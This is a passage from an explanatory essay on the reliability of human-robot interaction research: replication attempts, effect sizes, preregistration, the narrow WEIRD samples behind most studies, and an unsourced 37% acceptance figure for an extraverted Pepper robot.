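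Their conclusion seems fair. If each experiment compared two equal groups, only effects above about d = 0.62 would have been significant in the original study. If the true effect were 0.3, the chance of all three replications missing it would be only about 4%. An effect of 0.1 could still exist, but it would have little practical use and be far smaller than anything the first study could have detected. It also helps that the team repeated its own work, since nobody can say the replicators misunderstood the method.

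The other replications that Leichtmann and colleagues describe are harder to interpret:

| Replication | What it tested | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) | Whether people give a humanoid robot flattering answers, as an earlier study had found with a computer | 107 | No significant effect |
| Wijnen and colleagues (2020) | An earlier robot experiment, repeated in virtual reality | 38 | Didn't reproduce the original results |
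| Strait and colleagues (2020) | An effect on reaction times when a person shares a task with a robot, in Germany, the United States and Mexico | 47, 51 and 72 | Reproduced; lost data prevented a full test of a second hypothesis about how people see the robot |

The virtual-reality study was itself too small to support firm conclusions, and a simulated robot may not affect people as a real one does. The first result agrees with Heyselaar, who did not find that people were polite to a desktop computer, although the experiment behind it used a robot instead and so tested whether the effect extends to robots.

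The successful replication measured reaction times rather than opinions of a robot. In psychology, too, findings about basic mental processes have held up better than findings about social behaviour. Trust in a friendly robot is a social matter, so the poorer record of social findings is probably more relevant here. But four projects are too few to establish a failure rate, especially since Ullman and colleagues chose their experiment because they already doubted it.

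Some researchers think talk of a replication crisis goes too far. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober et al., 2025) cites Fanelli's argument that a healthy science shouldn't expect every result to replicate, since methods and populations change. This applies strongly to robots, because an effect that depended on their novelty, as Heyselaar suggests for computers, could have been real at first and then disappeared. That would explain a failed replication without any fault in the original study, but designers still couldn't rely on the old result.

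*Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* reports that the field's main conference added reproducibility as a theme in 2020. *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2024 workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, still described the size of the problem as unknown and called for laboratories to repeat experiments together.

More researchers now also preregister their experiments by publishing their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data. Leichtmann and colleagues found few preregistered robot studies overall, but the number had been rising in the three years before their review. Preregistration makes it much harder to choose outcomes or hypotheses afterwards, because readers can compare the plan with the paper. It doesn't make samples larger, though, or prevent lopsided comparisons, such as one between a friendly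 robot and an insulting one.

Several recent chatbot experiments are better protected against these problems than most robot research because recruiting hundreds of people for an online conversation is cheap. The large experiments by Schimmelpfennig's and Eder's teams, for example, found that human-like design and matched personalities added little or no trust. These results don't prove that the larger effects in earlier studies came from chance, since the machines and tasks also differed, but they are what we would expect if many of those effects were inflated.

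### Who takes part

Even a large and accurately estimated effect may apply only to people like the participants. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but “Uncanny”?*, reviewed 827 studies presented at the main human-robot interaction conference between 2006 and 2022. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes the societies that supply most participants in psychology.)

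Only 259 of the studies reported their location. Of the 272 locations reported, 74.6% were in Western countries. The United States accounted for 112 locations and Japan for 42, while only six were in countries below the World Bank's high-income level. Of the 9,977 participants whose nationality is known, 79.2% came from Western countries and nearly 64% from the United States. Among the 270 studies with clear information on education, 239 had highly educated participants. Men and women took part in similar numbers.

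These percentages describe the minority of studies that reported the information. Researchers may be less likely to mention a location that seems ordinary to them, such as their own American university, which would make the true imbalance greater, but researchers abroad may omit theirs just as often. Seaborn and colleagues also covered only one conference, so the figures may not hold for research published in journals or in languages other than English.

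A narrow sample can also increase d directly, because similar people's ratings are less spread out. Suppose making a robot friendly raises everyone's trust rating by half a point. If engineering students' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, d is 0.5. If a more varied group's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, d is only 0.4. Someone who compares the two studies might think that friendliness works better on students, when it raises trust equally in both groups.

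The more serious risk is that the effect itself differs between groups of people. A retired farmer who has never used a chatbot may take a cheerful robot's promises more literally than a computer science student does, or may find its cheerfulness silly. Experiments with students can't show which. The ten-country chatbot research found clear differences in how human the same chatbot seemed to people, so a personality tested in Michigan may not have the same effect in Lagos.

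### A 37% gain without a source

Some published figures have no visible supporting evidence. Fu (2025), in *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, a textbook on machines that recognise and express emotion, writes that an "extroverted" design for the robot Pepper raised its acceptance in the service industry by 37%. Fu then treats this acceptance figure as evidence about trust and reliance too, concluding that users are "more inclined to trust and rely on these robots" when the robots have distinct personalities.

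Fu cites no study for the 37%, and none of the 20 works in the book's bibliography is clearly about Pepper's personality. Searches in English and Chinese found no study that reports the figure. *Older adults' user experience with introvert and extravert humanoid robot personalities* (Zedda, Manca and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with extraverted and introverted versions of Pepper, in which 24 people aged 65 or over did exercises to train their memory and thinking. The experiment was not set in the service industry, and 24 people are too few to establish a gain as precise as 37%.

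The 37% figure would be hard to interpret even with a source. If 40% of customers had accepted the ordinary Pepper, a 37% increase could mean that about 55% accepted the extraverted one (37% more) or that 77% did (37 percentage points more). If acceptance was a questionnaire rating, the percentage depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. A rise from 3 to 4 on a 1-to-7 scale is a 33% gain, but the same answers on a 0-to-6 scale rise from 2 to 3, a 50% gain.

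Fu also doesn't say what the extraverted Pepper was compared with, how many people met it or what counted as acceptance. The same book credits another robot with improving autistic children's social skills by up to 41%, again without naming a study. The Pepper figure may come from a company presentation or a hard-to-find study, so it isn't necessarily false. But nobody can check it, so designers shouldn't use it to decide how outgoing to make a robot or how many people to recruit for a test.
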